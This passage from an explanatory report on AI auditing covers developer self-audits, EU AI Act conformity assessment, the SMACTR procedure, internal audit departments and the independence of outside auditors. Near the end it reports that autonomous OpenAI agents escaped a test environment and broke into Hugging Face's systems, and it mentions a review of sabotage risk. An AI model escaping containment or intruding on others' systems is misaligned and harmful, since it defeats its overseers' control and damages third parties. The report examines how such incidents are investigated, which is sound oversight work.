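The logs let investigators trace the late braking to the classifier, the lost history and the one-second delay. An auditor who knew only that the car braked too late might have blamed the brakes or the sensors. The logs didn't show why the operator failed to brake, but video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of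 its operators among the contributing factors.

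## Why developers so often do the auditing

Developers often audit their own systems because most of the checks in a component audit need training records, code or logs that only they hold. These first-party audits are common even where everyone would prefer an outsider. An audit by an independent outsider is a third-party audit, and one by the buyer, such as a hospital, is sometimes called a second-party audit.

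### Who takes part in the audits

In the 58 documents of their review, Davis and colleagues counted which people and organisations contribute to an audit:

| Role | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Developers | 46.6% |
| Auditors | 44.8% |
| Experts in the field of use, such as doctors | 44.8% |
| End users | 39.7% |
| External vendors | 25.9% |
| Policymakers | 17.2% |
| Management | 10.3% |

The average document gives three roles a part in the audit, and it often isn't clear who leads. Fewer than half of the documents use the word "auditor", and most of those don't give the auditor's position or qualifications. In US aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete specific training in the industry's quality standard. Fewer than 5% of the AI documents cite a standard or certification, so even a willing outsider would often have no agreed criterion to apply.

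Most of the documents only propose a method, so the percentages reflect both who has done the auditing and whom researchers would like to involve.

The review also puts the share of audits with an internal approach at "nearly 75%", but this figure may be unreliable. Davis and colleagues give no count of internal audits. They state the figure right after noting that only a quarter of the audits (25.9%) involve vendors, so it seems to be the remaining 74.1%. But an audit without a vendor isn't necessarily internal. The 58 documents include tests of two personality-prediction products by Rhea and colleagues, who worked from outside. A vendor's help doesn't make an audit external either, since the vendor may be the company that built the system.

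The review supports two weaker claims: developers take part in almost half of the audits, and most audits lack an independent outside auditor. It gives no separate figure for component audits. Davis and colleagues write only that developers "frequently" audit the links inside a system, and list developers as the role most associated with those links.

### Access, knowledge and timing

The simplest explanation is that developers have access that outsiders lack. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside auditors can often see only a model's outputs, for example through an API, while the company protects its training data and earlier versions of the model as trade secrets. An outsider with the API could discover that the sepsis system does badly in one ward, but would need the hospital's logs to find out that the ward's scales report weights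 in pounds, and the developers' records to find out whether the same error affected training.

Developers don't always have full access either. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied some of the training data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could check. A supplier that builds the hospital's chat assistant on another company's language model faces similar limits.

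Access is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The shortage of patients over 80 in the hospital's training data came from one line of code that removed records that lacked the patient's weight. A developer who remembers writing that line can find it in minutes, while an outsider may first have to work out how dozens of steps fit together. Sometimes an audit needs knowledge from several people. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of radiology software in which a radiologist and a data scientist had to sit together for hours and read every case the AI got wrong.

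Developers can also start auditing earlier. Raji and colleagues observe that external audits tend to happen after release, when a fault may already have harmed people. Before release, developers can still change the data, choose a different model or abandon the project. This advantage is larger when releases are frequent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would examine roughly one release in three.

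### Secrets, privacy and cost

Companies have reasons to keep outsiders away even when they have the time and skill to do an audit. Besides trade secrets, Goyal and colleagues mention personal data, and they cite research in which people used ordinary API access to extract training data or train a cheaper copy of a model. The hospital's most sensitive material is probably its patient records, and an outside auditor who wants to relabel 542 of them needs permission to read them.

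Davis and colleagues don't accept trade secrets as a sufficient excuse. They point to an international audit programme for medical devices that gives regulators full access to the systems they audit, although device makers have secrets too. This is a good argument for access to training records and code, but a weaker one for access to the weights of a leading language model, because a thief who copies the weights has the whole product and can remove its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk, such as "clean rooms", where auditors can inspect material but not take it away, and access that expires after a fixed time.

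Cost matters too, though the tests are often cheap. Gao and colleagues spent less than a dollar per endpoint comparing an API with the model it names. Most of the expense is people's time. Outsiders have to learn the system, engineers have to answer their questions, and someone has to set up secure access. A company that already employs the engineers avoids some of this expense, and it can postpone an internal audit more easily than an external one when a release is late.

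### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The law can also leave the job to developers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a check called a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, and Article 43 determines who carries it out:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections (points 2 to 8 of Annex III) | The provider |
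| Biometric systems, such as face recognition (point 1 of Annex III) | The provider or an outside body, if the provider has fully applied the official standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws require, often an outside body |

The outside body is usually a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has approved to check products. A tool that ranks job applicants would not need an outside check, but the hospital's sepsis model normally would, because software that helps doctors diagnose patients generally falls into a class of medical device that requires one.

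The self-assessment in Annex VI has three steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after release are consistent with the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. Annex VI doesn't require the assessors to be different people from the engineers who built the system.

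Authorities can still investigate later. The Act gives them access to the documentation and the training and test data, but they can demand the source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. The Act's preamble attributes the preference for self-assessment partly to professional certifiers' limited experience with this kind of risk, and describes the arrangement as suitable for "an initial phase".

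These rules were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because the review ends in 2024, the rules can't explain why developers took part in so many of its audits, but they will probably keep first-party audits common. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires an independent auditor, though only for a hiring tool's outputs.

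### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and eight co-authors designed the best-known procedure for first-party audits. The co-authors all worked at Google, and Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of which Google is a partner. Their procedure has a dedicated team inside the company check a product against the company's own ethical principles before release. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with two invented examples, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

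1. **Scoping.** The product team supplies its requirements and a statement of the principles that apply. The auditors hardly touch the system at this stage. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes who could suffer harm and how badly. A failed smile detector mostly disappoints customers, while a failed screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.
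2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who built which part and how the parts fit together. They interview the engineers, because each local decision may be sensible while the combination isn't. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis. For the photo booth, they might note that autistic people, or people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is unusual, may never trigger the camera.
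3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to gather the documents that should already exist, above all the datasheet and the model card. If some are missing, they can make the product team write them or write them themselves.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks from the mapping stage. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. With the photo booth, they find that the detector works worse for some groups.
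5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles, and agree with the engineers on a plan to repair the faults. They file all the documents in a design history and summarise them in a report. The photo booth company might retrain the model on more varied faces and ask customers to switch the automatic camera on themselves. The child abuse project might stop altogether.

The third stage of the photo booth example shows the risk of relying on documents. The auditors use a datasheet for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and find that 77.8% of the people in it are 45 or younger. The paper also reports that 85.8% are darker-skinned and 14.2% are lighter-skinned. These two figures are almost certainly reversed, as anyone who looked at a sample of the photographs would notice. An auditor who copied them would recommend collecting more photographs of the wrong group.

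SMACTR covers all four components, although Raji and colleagues don't organize it that way. The datasheet concerns the data, the model card and most of the tests concern the model and its output, and the switch for the automatic camera is part of the interface. The auditors also examine how the components connect, because the mapping stage includes a diagram of the whole system.

The paper doesn't report a real audit, so it provides no evidence of how many faults the procedure finds. The procedure also starts only after someone has decided to audit a product, so a company could follow all five stages for the photo booth and never apply them to the screening tool.

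### When the auditor is also the audited

The strongest arguments for internal audits are that they can go deeper and happen earlier. An external audit after release might show that the smile detector fails for some customers. An internal team can trace the failure to the training photographs and have the model retrained before the first booth opens. Raji and colleagues add that the documents from an internal audit can later help outsiders. They describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and think that slowing development is part of the benefit.

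One objection to internal auditing is that the company is judging itself. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. The company also chooses the principles it is audited against, controls much of the evidence, and can decide whether anyone outside reads the findings.

Dishonesty isn't the only risk. Developers and their colleagues tend to make the same assumptions, so they may overlook the same faults. Suppose the sepsis system has 100 faults, and the developers' own tests find 80 of them. These invented figures compare three ways of looking for the other 20:

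| Second check | Faults found | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague with full access, who shares most of the developers' assumptions and finds 30% of the rest | 6 | 14 |
| An outsider with only the API, who can look for half of the rest and finds 80% of those | 8 | 12 |
| An outsider with full access, who finds 80% of the rest | 16 | 4 |

With different numbers, the colleague would easily find more than the outsider who has only the API. But access and independence each remove a different obstacle, so an auditor with both should find the most.

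Aviation shows that a company's own checks can fail even in an industry with strict standards. Davis and colleagues open their review with the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. One cause they list is that Boeing changed the control software without adequate review. The US aviation regulator had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing employees. The case shows that a demanding standard is not enough if the people who apply it work for the company and lack full information about a late change, though it doesn't show that an outside team would have caught the fault.

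### A separate internal audit department

One remedy is to keep the auditors inside the company but separate them from the developers. Gomez and colleagues propose that leading AI companies copy the internal audit departments of banks and listed companies. The head of the department reports to the board, not to the managers whose work the department audits. An engineer who transfers into the department should wait some time before auditing controls they helped design.

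The proposal leaves open who does the work:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees only | They know the system, and sensitive material stays inside the company | Outsiders may not trust the results |
| Employees with outside specialists | It combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Responsibility can become unclear |
| An outside firm | It looks more independent and can start quickly | The firm knows the system less well and needs sensitive material |

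Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists when necessary. A company can also change how it staffs its audits as it grows. The British bank Monzo started in 2018 with an outside firm, later combined outside auditors with its own, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

The paper divides audits into three levels. At the model level, auditors check dangerous abilities and whether safeguards work. At the system level, they check the surrounding controls, such as who can reach the weights and whether logs record the right events. At the governance level, they check who may approve a release and whether the board gets the right information. A governance audit is the cheapest and stays valid longest, but it can miss technical faults completely. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had policies for handling security risks before its 2017 data breach, but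 it failed to fix a known weakness that attackers then used.

The scheme has a gap for the hospital's purposes because it has no separate level for training data quality. A company could set up the whole department and still never check its data labels. The board also has an interest in a successful release, so reporting to it protects auditors from the developers' manager but not from the company.

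The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that the company manages the most serious risks adequately. The code lets each company decide whether employees or outsiders provide that assurance.

Outside specialists don't always get to see the underlying evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. A reviewer working this way can spot a bad argument but is less likely to spot a false answer. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, another testing organisation, more direct access by letting it read the internal reasoning of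 two models, o3 and o4-mini, for a limited time and at a limited rate.

### The cooperative audit of Pymetrics

In a cooperative audit, outsiders lead the work and the company gives them access. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known example in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Pymetrics sold software that used simple computer games to screen job applicants, and told its customers that it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before release. Researchers from Northeastern University examined the source code and data to check whether the software did this, and whether mistakes or deliberate manipulation could get around the test.

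The auditors concluded that Pymetrics had implemented the test as it claimed. Nobody could have established this from the outputs alone, because good impact ratios might have come from luck or from a convenient set of applicants. The work fully counts as a component audit because it used the company's stated claim as the criterion and the code as evidence.

However, Davis and colleagues note that the researchers audited only one product and left out how it worked with other tools because they couldn't get the necessary access. The researchers said that defining what they were not auditing mattered as much as defining what they were. They also didn't establish that people who do well in the games do well at work, and a tool can pass every group at the same rate even if it chooses at random.

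Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees. The paper discloses this, and the payment doesn't make the finding wrong. But a company that pays for an audit can decline to commission another, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to let researchers read its code. The result is therefore good evidence about this one product but poor evidence about hiring software in general.

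### Independent auditors with deep access

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have an insider's access and an outsider's independence. The auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as a model's internals, the training process and records of decisions. They would verify an AI company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with outside standards.

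Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which express how far a reader can rely on an audit's result. At level 1, the lowest, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. They describe this level as the best of current practice, so even the strongest outside audits today take a good deal on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 soon for the most advanced companies, and consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally impossible for now.

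They also propose several safeguards for independence:

- Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company.
- People would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm, in either direction.
- Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor.
- A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

The contracts matter because a company that can try several auditors can choose to publish only the best result, like the supplier that tests its model on 20 samples.

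How to pay auditors remains an unsolved problem. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, since an auditor who depends on a client for next year's income has a reason to be lenient. Some of these authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, which is a reason to examine their proposal carefully but doesn't weaken the argument about access.

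They also want auditors to look beyond a system's components and examine computing hardware, security and management, warning that a sound result for one part can give a false impression of the risk from the whole company. But a team that has to cover an entire company in a few weeks may have little time left to look for a fault in the sepsis system's labels.

In practice, the choice is often between two kinds of outsider. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with a lot of access, with a larger number of third parties, who are more independent but see less. An embedded evaluator who spends months beside the developers may come to share their assumptions and so resemble the colleague in the table of invented faults.

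### Taking part is not the same as independence

An audit's independence depends more on what outsiders control than on whether they are present. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for an independent evaluation. The evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence, to run and repeat the tests, and to continue the work over time.

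They applied these ideas to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing, translated material into Kiswahili and co-authored the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran any of the models. Among the 12 projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, funding or access to models were at most partly independent.

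Twelve projects are a small sample, and the published documents the researchers used may leave out informal arrangements. But the same incentive applies to an auditor in California. If a developer supplies the computers and can withdraw access at any time, the auditor has a reason to avoid findings that might end the arrangement, even if the developer never threatens to end it.

### The outside inquiry at OpenAI

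A company can still decide much about how outsiders investigate it, as a recent incident shows. In 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, which METR published in August.

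Three people working for six days provide at most 18 working days, or about two and a half per question. That may be enough to read selected logs and interview staff, but it is not enough to repeat the failure many times with one component changed, which the researchers couldn't have done anyway without the main model. The inquiry fails two of the conditions set by Adan and colleagues: repeating the tests and continuing the work. Whether it meets their condition on publication depends on what OpenAI removed. OpenAI may have used its right to remove material only to protect real secrets, but readers of the report can't check.

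The law didn't require more. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in didn't have to be reported under that law.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and agreed to bring in outside auditors. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name?*. The commitments are voluntary. In December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026.

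Dates have been announced, but little is publicly known about whether these auditors will get training data, weights, code and logs, be allowed to test models themselves, or be free to publish their findings without the company's consent. The accord's minimum standards concern internal controls, which suggests the audits will cover management and security more than labels or model behaviour.

Those standards are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The companies may therefore sign the first contracts, which set the terms on scope, access and publication, before the auditors have common standards to apply.
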